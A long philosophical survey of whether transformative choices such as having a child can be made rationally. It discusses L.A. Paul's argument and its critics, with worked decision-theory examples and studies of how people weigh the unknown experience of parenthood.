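In their model, a person gives each consideration a weight, and the weights add up to 1. She also gives each option a score from 0 to 1 on every consideration. An option's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights. A woman called Mary, for example, gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to the cost of a child and 0.25 to what parenthood would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, so that consideration scores 1 for having one and 0 for staying childless. The couple's finances are stable but not ideal, so cost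 scores 0.5 for each option. Before she considers the feel, the totals are:

- having a child: 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575
- staying childless: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

Even if how it feels to have a child counted entirely against having one, the childless option would gain 0.25, for a total of 0.425. Having a child would still score higher, so Mary can rationally choose it without knowing what it will be like.

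In general, a choice is rational if the gap between the two options, leaving out the feel, is at least as large as the weight of the feel. Mary's choice is rational because her gap is 0.4 and the weight is 0.25. If the feel had more than half of the total weight, no gap could be large enough. Reuter and Messerli therefore call subjective value central when it counts for at least as much as all other considerations combined.

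Giving the feel a lower weight makes a rational choice possible but doesn't guarantee it. If cost had counted entirely against having a child, Mary's two options would have been only 0.05 apart, and the feel could have reversed the result. Reuter and Messerli also tested the 32 possible combinations of five other considerations, all with equal weight and each entirely for or entirely against having a child. If the feel has a weight just under 0.5, the choice is rational in only two combinations, those where all five considerations agree. The choice is rational in 12 combinations if the weight is just under 0.375, and in all 32 if it is 0.16.

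To find out what weights people use, the researchers first asked 81 people to name the three things they would consider most important in a transformative decision. They used the answers to write six statements, and other people rated the importance of each from 0 to 10. The researchers asked 81 people about having a child, 39 about becoming a vampire, and 41 about whether to stay on Earth under alien rule or leave for an unknown planet. (The paper gives a total of 181 participants, but these groups add up to 161.) They excluded 28 people from the parenthood group for already having children, which left 53.

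Imagining what parenthood would feel like ranked fourth of six considerations, with an average rating of 7.68, but it was not significantly different from the top three. Imagining what the experience would feel like ranked second in the vampire case and first in the alien case, where it was not significantly ahead of the rest. Reuter and Messerli divided each person's rating for this consideration by the sum of that person's six ratings. In the parenthood case, it had 17% of the weight on average, far below the 50% it would need to be central.

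The researchers also applied each person's weights to the 32 possible combinations. On average, people deciding about parenthood could choose rationally in about 65% of them, and people in the alien case in 59%. Only six of the 53 people in the parenthood group had less than an even chance of choosing rationally. These figures don't measure how many people do choose rationally, because the researchers did not ask whether cost or a partner's wishes counted for or against a child and so treated all 32 combinations as equally likely.

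The 17% is about what any consideration would get if someone rated all six equally, since each would then have a sixth of the weight, or 16.7%. Someone who gave the feel a 10 could make it central, with at least half the weight, only by giving the other five an average of 2 or less. Hardly anyone would rate five reasonable considerations that low, however much they cared about the feel. Some of the statements also describe ways of deciding rather than benefits or harms, such as reading about parenthood or discussing it with a partner, and people may do these things partly to find out what it would be like. The study gives good evidence that people consider many things when they think about having a child, but much weaker evidence that the feel matters little to them.

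### What people weigh and what they should weigh

The psychologist Hechtlinger, in *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, distinguishes how people make transformative decisions from how they should make them, and says that very little is known about how they actually make them. Reuter and Messerli accept the distinction, but point out that Paul's claim about the importance of subjective value is partly a claim about what people in her culture care about. A survey can test that part, provided the ratings measure how much people care.

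Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, argue that the ratings may reflect what psychologists call the evaluability bias. People tend to give little weight to things they find hard to evaluate, even when those things are important to them. A novice buying a diamond may choose by size because he can't judge clarity, although he would care about clarity if he learned how to assess it. Similarly, people might give the feel of parenthood a low weight because they know they can't judge it.

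Chituc and colleagues repeated the parenthood survey with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. The ratings were higher than in the original study, but the order was the same:

| Consideration | Original study | Repeat study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What parenthood will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
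| Openness to becoming a different person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

They then asked participants to imagine they could spend 24 hours in a possible future as the parent of their own child, and come back with vivid memories of it. Of the 100 participants, 76 said they would go, and 91% of those would pay for the chance. The median offer was $150. Among people who wanted children but were unsure, 96% would go, compared with 47% of those who were certain they did not want children.

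These answers suggest that people want to know what parenthood is like, even if they give it a modest rating. They don't show that knowing this would decide their choice. A day as a parent would also teach someone how parenthood would affect her work and relationships, and many participants said they wanted to learn about such changes. Chituc and colleagues propose a more direct test, which asks whether people would, after that day, give more weight to what parenthood is like.

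Even a perfect survey would leave open what people ought to weigh. If a rational choice is one that best serves a person's own concerns, it matters how much she cares what the outcome will feel like. She can choose without knowing this if she cares little about it, but if she ignores it only because she can't judge it, she may be leaving out something that matters to her. Chang thinks that some people are simply wrong about what is at stake. In her view, if May had treated the operation as a way of getting the best experiences, he would have misunderstood his choice, even if everyone surveyed agreed with him. Surveys matter more to Kauppinen, who cites people's willingness to give up happiness for other goods as evidence that those goods are more important. If most people would not make that trade, he would need another argument.

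## Could the unknown experience outweigh everything that is known?

Chang thinks that known benefits and harms can give an unfamiliar life a rough overall value. Paul replies that what the life feels like could overturn that value. She imagines someone who wants a child so that some of her DNA will reach future generations. She can value this without knowing what parenthood is like, but parenthood might feel so bad that passing on her DNA would no longer be worth it. Paul says the experience could "swamp" this benefit and every other known one. The joy of parenthood could also be great enough to outweigh everything known to count against having a child.

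Paul accepts that a known benefit can outweigh what an experience feels like when little is at stake, as with the cash reward for tasting Vegemite. For a choice as large as parenthood, she says, anyone who relies on known benefits has to show that some of them are big enough to outweigh what being a parent feels like. She thinks it much more likely that the experience would outweigh the benefits.

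### How large the known advantage must be

Suppose that an option's value is the sum of two parts, its non-subjective value O and its subjective value S. Option A is better than option B whatever the feel only if A would win even with the worst feel it could have and the best feel B could have:

O(A) − O(B) > highest possible S(B) − lowest possible S(A)

Suppose A is having a child, B is staying childless, and the known benefits and harms put A ahead by 40 (all the numbers here are invented). The woman choosing knows what her childless life is like, and S(B) is 5. If parenthood could feel anywhere from −30 to 30, the right-hand side is at most 5 − (−30) = 35. Since 40 is more than 35, she should have the child, because even at worst she would end up 5 points ahead. If the range were −60 to 60, the right-hand side could be as high as 65, so the known advantage would be too small, and at worst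 she would end up 25 points behind.

(If the feel of both options is unknown, the test can be too strict. A cheerful temperament might raise both, so the worst of one may never occur alongside the best of the other.)

A choice that fails the test can still be rational. Suppose the woman has evidence that parenthood would, on average, feel neither good nor bad to someone like her, so that the expected value of S(A) is 0. The expected value of having a child is then higher by 40 + 0 − 5 = 35, even with the wider range. If every value from −60 to 60 were equally likely, she would know that her chance of ending up worse off was about one in five, though she might still dislike that risk.

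So the woman can choose without any probabilities if she has narrow enough bounds on how parenthood could feel. If she has probabilities, or just a good estimate of the average, she can choose even when the bounds are wide. If she has neither, the sum gives her no answer. (Bounds also help only if they cover outcomes she hasn't thought of.)

The mere possibility that the unknown experience will outweigh everything known is therefore a weak objection, since any ordinary gamble can turn out badly enough to wipe out its advantages. Paul's argument requires that the chooser can put neither bounds nor probabilities on the experience's value. She claims in a footnote that prospective parents cannot restrict the range of values, or their probabilities, in any reasonable way. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, citing reports, behaviour and similar experiences as evidence. If such evidence supports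 even a rough estimate of the experience's average value, known benefits can settle many choices, even though the experience might turn out to outweigh them. If it supports no estimate, Chang needs another way to limit how much the experience could matter.

### When the two parts do not simply add

The test assumes that how a life feels doesn't change what its other goods are worth. Suppose O(A) is 60 and O(B) is 20, which is still a lead of 40. Suppose also that if parenthood felt as bad as −30, the woman would be too unhappy to get much out of family life, and its other goods would be worth only half as much. Having a child would then be worth 30 − 30 = 0, and staying childless would be worth 20 + 5 = 25. Having the child would be the worse option, even though it passed the test.

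The parts of an outcome can also combine so that the unknown experience can't outweigh the known goods. For example, someone might think that finishing her life's work matters more than any amount of unhappiness. Whether or not she thinks this, she has to compare whole outcomes, considering each way the experience might feel together with its effect on everything else.

### Villiger's defence of Paul

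Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, defends the swamping argument against Reuter and Messerli and against Kauppinen. In Reuter and Messerli's model, Mary could rationally have a child because what it would feel like had a weight of only 0.25 and could score no lower than 0. Villiger objects that this lower limit comes from the scale, which measures whether an option meets a consideration, not how bad the outcome could be. If Mary scores a neutral outcome 0.5 and a good one 0.8, the worst possible outcome might be 0 or −2. At −2, having a child would score 0.575 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.075, which is less than the 0.175 that staying childless gets from the other considerations alone.

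Reuter and Messerli could answer that Mary should give the feel more weight if it could be that bad, but she would have to know how bad it could be before she could choose the weight. Villiger adds that Mary can't take the weight from an earlier decision, because there is no reason to think the feel matters equally in having a child, changing career and emigrating.

Against Kauppinen, Villiger argues that a couple who somehow knew that a child would make them massively unhappy would most likely not have one, however well it fitted the story of their relationship. Happiness also does not always recover. Villiger cites British and German panel surveys in which parents' life satisfaction had dropped by the time the child was two or three and stayed lower for years. Individual parents varied widely around these averages. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, who used the same German data, found a lasting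 decline in 7.2% of parents and no long-term effect in 88.4%. In a separate German survey of 1,228 parents, about 20% said they regretted parenthood, and the ages of their children made little difference.

These figures count against Kauppinen's view, because they show that a lasting loss is a real possibility. But they also count against the claim that a prospective parent has no probabilities to work with, since anyone who has read them has some idea how often parenthood goes badly. The figures are a poorer guide to how badly it goes, and they measure life satisfaction, which is not quite the same as subjective value.

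Villiger's own solution relies on evidence of this kind. He thinks a woman who wants a child can rationally have one if three conditions hold: (1) her earlier desires for life-changing outcomes have mostly led to good experiences, (2) parents who also wanted their children report that being a parent feels good overall, and (3) the known value of having a child is at least as great as the whole value of staying childless, including how it feels. She can infer from the first two that the expected value of how parenthood feels is positive. She doesn't need to know how positive, because given the third, any positive amount makes having a child the better option.

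Some evidence supports the second condition. Villiger cites a study by Su in which parents who had intended to have a child were about as satisfied with life as childless people, and more satisfied than parents who had not intended it. He also cites Donath's interviews with mothers who regretted having children. Of the 13 whose decisions she described, 11 had not wanted a child for its own sake or had not thought the decision through. Because Donath interviewed only mothers with regrets, her findings can't show how often people who want children come to regret having them.

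Villiger's three conditions, which he calls controls on swamping, control only the average. Parenthood could still have a value of −60 for a woman who meets all three. The first condition is also hard for young people to meet, because they may have made few life-changing choices to learn from.

### Finding limits to the feel

An earlier paper, *A rational route to transformative decisions* (Villiger, 2021), instead looks for bounds on how good or bad the unknown experience could be. It starts from something Paul accepts about durian. People who have never tasted it know that it is only a fruit, so there is a limit to how good or bad eating it could be. *Breaking Up Rationally* (Villiger and de Vries, 2025) applies the idea to leaving a long-term partner. Someone who has coped well with being left before, and who enjoys solitude, can judge that leaving is unlikely to feel terrible. If the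 known case for leaving is strong, how leaving feels is then unlikely to outweigh it.

Villiger doubts that any earlier experience is similar enough to parenthood to set such limits, so he relies instead on two claims about experience in general. One is that nothing can feel infinitely good or bad, because lives end. This doesn't help the woman in the example much. It implies that there is a lower limit, but she needs to know whether that limit is −30 or −60.

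The test is more useful to people whose present life is already close to unbearable. Villiger takes the example of gender transition from the philosopher McKinnon, who writes that for many trans people, not transitioning means deep and lasting misery. They know that their lives can't get much worse, but that transitioning might make them much better. The best that not transitioning (B) could feel is hardly better than the worst that transitioning (A) could feel, so even a small known advantage of transitioning is enough to decide in its favor.

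Villiger's other general claim is that the worst experiences lie further from neutral than the best ones, since it is easier to suffer intensely for a long time than to be intensely happy for a long time. Suppose that parenthood could feel anywhere from −60 to 40. If the woman treats every value as equally likely, its expected feel is −10. Villiger concludes that someone who is content without children, and doesn't want any, can rationally stay childless. (He leaves non-subjective value out of this calculation. With a known lead of 40, having a child would still be ahead by 25.)

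This conclusion seems too easy. By the same reasoning, any contented person should refuse every experience whose limits she didn't know, if she were deciding only on how it would feel. The human capacity for agony is also poor evidence about parenthood in particular.

### Sharks

Villiger explains Paul's exception for shark attacks as a case of knowing one end of the range. People may not know how bad an attack could get, but even the best version would feel worse than neutral. This upper limit is enough to reject an option if the alternative is better. To choose an unfamiliar option for its known benefits, a person needs a lower limit on how bad the experience could be. The shark case therefore shows that people can set a limit on an experience they have never had, but it doesn't show that prospective parents have the lower limit they would need to choose to have a child.

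Campbell and Mosquera argue that Paul cannot separate such cases from the others. Daoust (2021), in *Transformative Experiences, Rational Decisions and Shark Attacks*, sets out their argument with a series of unfamiliar lives. The first contains one second of intense pain a day, the second two seconds, and so on up to a life of permanent pain. The last life is as plainly terrible as a shark attack, and the first isn't. If people can judge only the plainly terrible lives without living them, then at some point one more second of pain must turn a life they can't judge into one they can. If that point fell between 5,000 and 5,001 seconds, someone could tell that the life with 5,001 seconds was worse than the life with one, but couldn't tell whether the life with 5,000 was.

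Villiger puts the boundary between no pain and one second of intense pain, because intense pain is bad however short it is. That reasoning holds for an isolated pain, such as the pain of sticking a sharp tool into your thigh. But the series consists of whole lives, and a day with one second of intense pain can still be a very good day.

Daoust's solution is that people can partly imagine a shark attack, and that an attack could only frustrate whatever core preferences they came to have. Parenthood, by contrast, might satisfy some of a person's new preferences and frustrate others. This explains why most people find the shark case easy, but it assumes that people can know something about preferences they don't yet have.

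A simpler answer may be that each extra second of pain slightly lowers the upper bound on how good a life could feel, so what people know doesn't change suddenly anywhere in the series. This answer creates a problem for Paul. If facts about pain can lower the upper bound for a life that someone has never lived, then facts about sleepless nights, or about how most parents feel towards their children, should also give that person some evidence of how parenthood could feel.

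Still, a limit on how good or bad an experience could be can seem obvious to people who haven't had it and yet be wrong. In his 2024 survey of the debate, Villiger quotes Carel and colleagues, who report that people with conditions such as paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people do when they imagine being in that state. Healthy people who were sure that such a life must feel bad would therefore set the upper limit too low.

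### Would the feel swamp discovery too?

The feel of the experience could also outweigh the value of discovery, on which Paul's solution depends. Suppose finding out what parenthood is like is worth another 10 points to the woman in the example. Her known lead rises from 40 to 50, which is still less than the 65 she needs with the wider range.

Critics also ask what kind of value discovery has. As Villiger explains in a survey, if the value lies in the experience of discovering, the woman can't know it beforehand, just as she can't know how the rest of the experience will feel. If it lies in something else, such as having a broader range of experience, it is another non-subjective value, and how the experience feels can outweigh it. Discovery is also little help in choosing between two unfamiliar lives, because she would discover something either way.

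Paul's view that a transformative choice is about what kind of person to become suggests a way out. On this view, considering discovery replaces adding up values, so how the experience feels has nothing to outweigh. But Kauppinen could say the same about choosing by the story of a life. If Paul can set aside how parenthood will feel when she recommends discovery, she needs to explain why Kauppinen can't set it aside too.

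### When the known values change as well

The woman's known lead of 40 may not be fixed either. Villiger's survey points out that when someone's core preferences change, non-subjective value can be as hard to know in advance as subjective value. She may prize her independence now and hardly miss it as a parent, or find that it mattered more than she thought. If her lead could end up anywhere from 10 to 60, the feel of parenthood could outweigh it even within the narrow range, because 10 is less than 35.

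In his 2023 paper, Villiger answers that such changes may follow a pattern. He cites Lönnqvist and colleagues, who found that women, though not men, tended to place more value on tradition, stability and self-restriction when they became parents. A woman who knows this can adjust her estimates, although her own values may not change in the same way as the average woman's.

The difficulty affects only goods whose value depends on what she cares about. If other people's health and safety matter regardless of what she cares about, a change in her preferences can't make them matter less, though it could make her worse at noticing that they matter.

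## Does choosing for other people's welfare avoid the problem?

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to move abroad to run a vaccination programme. She doesn't know what her life there would feel like, but the programme would probably save thousands of children. However miserable she might be, her misery seems unlikely to outweigh so many lives. Choosing for the good of others therefore seems to avoid Paul's problem, because the chooser's own experience is only a small part of what is at stake.

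Sebo and Paul argue that altruists face the problem too. They discuss effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to try to do the most good they can, usually by comparing the expected results of their options. In the main example, a student with this aim could go to graduate school or law school, or work in finance and give away millions. The first two lives would be a lot like college, so she can picture them fairly well. Finance is harder to picture, and it might change her. She might lose her commitment to giving, or come to believe that she has to spend more on herself in order to do good. She can't tell now whether such a change of mind would mean that she had learned something true or that she was making an excuse.

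She could look for evidence in other people's careers, in her own past or in a summer internship, but Sebo and Paul find weaknesses in all three. When they wrote, the movement was too young for long-term studies of people who had taken well-paid jobs in order to give. Even good studies would leave her unsure which of those people she resembled. An internship might teach her little about what the life is like unless it also changed what she wants.

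These obstacles are serious, but they differ somewhat from a prospective parent's. The student mainly needs to know how much she would give and for how long, and researchers can count donations without knowing what working in banking feels like.

The argument has more force if it also covers the people an altruist wants to help, because their welfare consists partly of experiences that the altruist may never have had. Suppose a government official is considering whether to move 1,000 people from remote fishing villages to a city. The official has never lived in a fishing village, and the villagers have never lived in a city, so nobody involved knows what the move would be like for the villagers. Even an official who cares about them can't use that concern to work out how good or bad the experience would be. The move might also change what the villagers care about, and they would then judge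 it by values they had gained from it.

### What the official needs to know

How much this matters depends on what welfare is. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person gets what she wants. Others think that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

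| Theory of welfare | What the official must know | How much the unknown feel matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure | How pleasant or painful the villagers' lives in the city would be | Most, because nothing else counts |
| Satisfied desires | What the villagers want, what they would want after the move, and whether they would get it | Less, except where they want a certain kind of experience |
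| A list of objective goods | Which goods are on the list, how much each is worth, and how the move would affect them | Least, unless enjoyment is on the list |

Not knowing what city life would feel like is therefore most serious for a hedonist. But even a hedonist only needs to know how pleasant it would be, and Dougherty and colleagues would expect the official to be able to estimate that.

Chang points out that on a desire theory, a person's life goes better because she gets what she wants, not because she feels satisfied. If a villager wants her grandchildren to go to school and they do, her life goes better even if she feels no satisfaction. The harder problem for this theory is that the move could change her desires. An official who uses a list of objective goods can look up death rates and school places, but she has to defend her list to villagers who might have written a different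 one.

### Averages

The best reply to Sebo and Paul is that someone who chooses for many people doesn't have to predict how each of them will fare. She needs only a good estimate of the average. Suppose records of earlier moves show that 70% of people gained 10 points of welfare and 30% lost 5. (The figures are invented.) The average gain is then

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

An official who simply adds up welfare now has a good reason to go ahead. She can expect about 700 of the 1,000 villagers to gain and about 300 to lose, for a total gain of 5,500 points.

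A villager who treats these percentages as her own chances will also calculate an expected gain of 5.5, but she faces more risk than the official does. If one villager's result doesn't depend on another's, the average gain for all 1,000 will almost certainly be between 5 and 6. But each villager will end up either 10 points better off or 5 points worse off, and she can't tell which from the average. She also has more reason to worry that she is unlike the people in the records, because the official needs the villagers to resemble those people only as a group.

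The average gain also doesn't justify the decision to the 300 people who lose. Each of them can object that her neighbours' gains do nothing for her, and adding up welfare leaves out any right she might have to refuse. If the official could identify these people in advance and let them stay, the average gain would rise to 0.7 × 10 = 7, so even someone who cares only about total welfare would want to know who they are.

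Even excellent data may not show how a choice affects each person's welfare. Paul and Healy explain in *Transformative Treatments* that researchers can never observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so they compare groups and report the average difference. Suppose half the people who stay in their villages score 40 for welfare and half score 60, while half of those who move score 45 and half score 65. The average gain from moving is 5. Everyone who moved might have gained 5. Or those who would have scored 40 might have risen to 65 while those who would have scored 60 fell to 45, so that half gained 25 and half lost 15. Both possibilities fit the scores, and even a perfect randomised trial could not show which was true.

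Large numbers also help only when people's results are mostly independent. If nobody has ever made such a move, the official might be 70% confident that city life would suit everyone and 30% confident that it would suit nobody. The expected gain is still 5.5 per person, but there is now a 30% chance that all 1,000 villagers will lose. Moving 10,000 people instead would not reduce that chance. Averages are therefore much more useful for a policy that other people have already lived under than for the first of its kind.

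### One child instead of a thousand

Parents deciding whether their deaf baby should get a cochlear implant are choosing for only one child, so gains to other children can't make up for a bad result. The surgically fitted device stimulates the auditory nerve and can let the child perceive sound, including speech. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, notes that implants are generally thought to work best if children get them before age three, which is too early for the children to decide for themselves. Nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who may find it hard to imagine what growing up deaf would be like.

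People also disagree about which results to average. Medical researchers often measure an implant's success by how fluently the child speaks, while Deaf advocates would measure it by the child's access to any language, including sign language. An early implant may improve a child's speech but harm their overall language and emotional development if it limits access to signing. The same children could therefore have a good average on one measure and a poor one on the other.

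In the Disability Visibility Project's *Interview with Dr. Laura Mauldin* (2016), Mauldin, who wrote a book about the implants, says that the decision was fairly uncontroversial for most of the parents she saw, though some struggled with it. This doesn't show that those parents knew what either life would be like. Hearing parents may choose the implant easily because it leads to the life more like their own.

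The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of parents deciding whether their deaf child should get an implant to argue that choosing for someone else doesn't remove Paul's problem. If Paul is right, a person who grows up either deaf or with an implant can't assign a subjective value to the life she would have had otherwise. It seems that she then couldn't claim the other life would have been better for her, so perhaps her parents could choose either option without harming her.

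That conclusion is too quick, because someone can be worse off without being able to picture the life she missed. A woman whose parents never let her learn to read may be unable to imagine what novels would have meant to her, but she can still say that her parents harmed her. The implant case is harder because people reasonably disagree about which life is better. Deaf communities offer friendships and a culture that hearing communities don't, and many disability advocates think that being deaf is different from being able to hear, but not worse.

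### Being glad afterwards

The parents might instead ask how they will feel about their choice later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. Their deaf friends value their lives and do not wish they had been cured as babies. The parents predict that if they refuse the implant, they will love the deaf adult Stevie becomes and be glad that they refused. They conclude that they should refuse.

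Expecting to be glad of a choice is often a good reason to make it. One evening Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, and she had good reason to work because she realised she would be glad of it the next day. But Stevie's parents can predict that, whether they accept or refuse the implant, they will love the son who grows up as a result and be glad of their choice. The same reasoning therefore supports both options.

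Harman argues that one of two choices can be unreasonable even if a person would be glad to have made either. A 14-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but also that she would be glad if she waited. She should wait, because her life would go much better. If she had the baby, her gladness would be reasonable because she would love that particular child. She does not love that child now, so she does not yet have this reason. A preference can therefore be reasonable after a choice even though it would have been unreasonable before it.

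The strength of the later feeling isn't a reliable guide either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be glad whichever way she chose, but more intensely glad if she had the baby, because love arouses stronger feelings than prudence does.

Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad is usually some evidence that a choice is right. It was good evidence for working on the paper because she would be glad only if working turned out to be the better choice. It is poor evidence if the chooser knows that her gladness would come from misleading information, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

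Harman also believes that being deaf is worse than hearing, so she thinks Stevie's parents should choose the implant. Howard doubts this and thinks that refusing it might be right, but she agrees that the parents' reasoning is bad. She thinks they should consider whether Stevie will be glad, not just whether they will. But even Stevie's approval would not be enough. Howard retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini circus family whose father broke his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it, but that hardly justifies what his father did.

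Howard objects that all these arguments consider only the future that one option would lead to. The clown might have been just as glad to grow up with unbroken legs. Howard thinks later attitudes can help to justify a choice only if the chooser compares them across all the relevant futures. This is an improvement, but the comparison may end in a tie, as it probably would for Stevie. The comparison is more informative if he would be glad of one choice and regret the other. Harman leaves open whether even that would be decisive, because a later aversion might make it reasonable to regret a choice that was right.

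Paul and Healy show that the same difficulty can affect a whole experiment. They imagine psychologists who randomly assign students to be bitten by a vampire or to be in a control group. Before the experiment, only a few students want to be vampires. Afterwards, everyone who was bitten reports a richer life and has no wish to go back, while the control group's preferences have not changed. The psychologists can't tell from these results whether the bite satisfied a wish the students already had without knowing it or replaced their old preferences with new ones.

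The official would have the same trouble if she asked people from earlier moves whether they were glad to have left their villages. She would learn more by asking how well they sleep, how often they are lonely and whether they can afford food. Their answers would still depend partly on what they had become used to, but less on whether they identified with their new lives. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) discusses a similar worry about asking parents what parenthood is worth, since their answers may reflect gladness that their children exist.

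### Whose values should count

Chang discusses a version of this problem from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A man doesn't want to become the "boring type" who has children. He then has a child, becomes boring in the way he predicted, and is happy. Having a child looked bad by his old values and good by his new ones. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that he had no stable set of preferences to choose by and could only make a leap of faith.

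Chang thinks ordinary theories of rational choice can handle the case. The man could follow his present preferences after learning what he is likely to want later. Learning that he would probably be delighted might make him willing to take the risk, or might put him off if he suspected that the delight would be self-deception. Alternatively, he could ask which set of preferences an ideal version of himself who knew all the relevant facts about his life would favour. He could also wait, or divide the choice into smaller steps.

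These suggestions help Stevie's parents less. A baby has no present preferences about being deaf. An ideally informed Stevie would know which life was better for him, but his parents have no way to consult him. If they wait until he can decide, they will miss the years when an implant is thought to work best. The villagers are in a better position, since they already have preferences and a few families could spend a winter in the city before anyone decided for the rest.

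Sebo and Paul think altruists have a special reason not to rely only on their present values. Someone who expects to be just as rational and well informed in the future seems biased if she ignores what she will value then. She could give her present and future values equal weight, but she may have several possible futures with different values. The student might find that she would wish she were a lawyer if she became an academic, a banker if she became a lawyer, and an academic if she became a banker.

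Some people would say that the official shouldn't choose the standard at all, because welfare policy must follow people's own conceptions of welfare. If the villagers think that a good life depends on boats and neighbours, she must judge the move by its effect on those, even if she thinks comfort matters more. The case for this view is strong, because outsiders often misjudge lives unlike their own, and an official who applied her own theory of welfare would be imposing it on people who may reject it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a similar standard for "nudges", policies that steer people towards an option but leave them free to refuse it. They say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

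The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this test is unclear when a policy changes the people who do the judging. Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the values a person holds at different times. Suppose the move is worth −20 to a villager by her present values and 30 by those she would have afterwards. With equal weights, the result is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 30 = 5, which favours moving. If her present values get 60% of the weight, the result is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 30 = 0, and if they get more than 60%, she should stay. The method doesn't determine the right weights. Paul also objects that it needs a common scale for the two sets of values, which may be hard to find.

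The weights matter much less when a policy is good according to both sets of values. Both before and after a vaccination programme, parents want their children to survive measles, so the doctor can help them without deciding whether to follow their earlier or later values.

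## Can duties and rights decide when the results are unknown?

Suppose the doctor who may move abroad to run a vaccination programme has promised her present clinic that she will stay until the spring. She can know that leaving in January would break her promise without knowing what life abroad would feel like or how many children the programme would save. Philosophers call this kind of moral reason a *constraint*, meaning that it counts against an act even if the act would have the best results. If constraints can settle a transformative choice, the person choosing may not need to know the value of the outcome, which Paul thinks she cannot know.

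### What Paul concedes

When Paul first wrote about parenthood, she set moral considerations aside. She took no position on whether moral deliberation aims to maximise value, or even whether it is a form of rational deliberation. Her argument applies only to people who choose by what the result would be like for them. She repeats this in *Transformative Choice* (2015), a reply to her critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it can be appropriate to ignore what the result would be like when a choice has moral stakes.

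Paul says that a version of her argument still applies when people take wider considerations into account, such as a child's effect on the environment, unless these far outweigh what parenthood would be like. This treats a moral consideration as one more value in the sum, whereas a constraint rules an option out regardless of its value. In the invented sum at the start, having a child came out at 55 and staying childless at 40. If having a child now would break a serious promise, someone who believes in constraints would rule it out rather than subtract 10 or 20 from the 55, and she would do the same if the value were 500 or unknown.

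### Acting on commitments

McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, argues that Paul's own solution, choosing for the sake of discovery, leaves out moral reasons and a person's existing commitments. In McQueen's example, Julia, a doctor from a small English town, is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what working there will be like or how it will change her. On Paul's proposal, she should ask whether she wants to find out. But Julia already knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and McQueen thinks this gives her a good reason to go. Similarly, someone who values friendship will miss a football match to comfort a friend whose mother has died, without comparing how the two evenings would feel.

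McQueen calls the values, roles and commitments that a person endorses her "practical identity". One objection is that a transformative experience may change this identity, and that Julia may come home no longer caring about medicine. McQueen answers that a person can want her decision to reflect what she cares about now, and that worrying too much about how she will change may even show a lack of commitment. This is a fair answer for people who care little about what their future will feel like, but it is less helpful to someone whose present commitments include looking after her future self.

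McQueen also thinks that people should be able to justify their choices to those they affect. "To find out what it would be like" would be a poor answer to a man who asked his wife why she had married him, or to a child who asked why her parents had her. McQueen would accept a mother's answer that she wanted to love and care for someone, or that she believed she would be a good parent.

But a prospective mother's belief that she would be a good parent is a prediction. Julia's reason for going to Syria also depends on a prediction, that she would be useful there. She can probably judge this from her training and the hospital's needs, without knowing how the work would feel. A prospective mother may find her prediction harder to make, because how well she treats a child will depend partly on how being a parent makes her feel.

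Commitments also differ from duties. Julia's love of medicine gives her a reason only as long as she endorses it, whereas a promise to her patients would bind her even if she lost interest in them. People can also be committed to terrible causes, so a choice that fits someone's practical identity isn't necessarily morally acceptable.

McQueen offers this as an addition to Paul's account, not a refutation, since Paul already allows that people can choose on grounds other than experience. McQueen cites the philosopher Barnes's example of a queen who rationally decides to have a child because the throne needs an heir.

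### What a person has to know

Moral reasons differ in how much they require a person to know about the future. Some depend on what the act is, some on the risk it imposes, and some on its results. A woman who is thinking of having a child could have reasons of all three kinds:

| What the reason depends on | Example | What she has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The act itself | Trying for a baby now would break a promise to her partner | What she promised, and whether he has released her |
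| The risk imposed | She might pass on a serious inherited disease | How likely this is, and how bad the disease is |
| The results | Elderly relatives depend on her for food | Whether she could still feed them if she had a child |

Suppose she promised her partner that they would not try for a baby until they both agreed, and she is thinking of secretly stopping contraception. This would break her promise and deceive him, even if he was later delighted to be a father. Or suppose she could pay for fertility treatment only with money she holds in trust for her younger brother. The money is his, so she may not spend it, however happy the child would make the whole family. Authority can belong to other people too, though it is harder to say who may give it away. In both cases, the facts she needs are about the past and the present.

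Paul suggests separating responsibility for a transformative choice from praise or blame for its outcome, because the person choosing may have been unable to foresee who she would become. This could reasonably excuse a woman who has a child and turns out to be an unhappy mother, but it would not excuse her for deceiving her partner, since she knew what she was doing at the time.

The risk of an inherited disease is different because she needs some forecast, though not certainty. If she has a gene that gives any child of hers a 50% chance of a severe disease, she has a reason not to conceive, even though no one knows whether the child would be ill. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that the size of a risk can matter morally in itself. In his view, riskier killings of innocent people are worse than less risky ones, other things being equal, partly because they show greater disrespect for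 the victim. A geneticist can tell the woman that the risk is 50%, but she also has to judge how bad the disease would be. If that depends on what living with it is like, she may be judging an experience she has never had.

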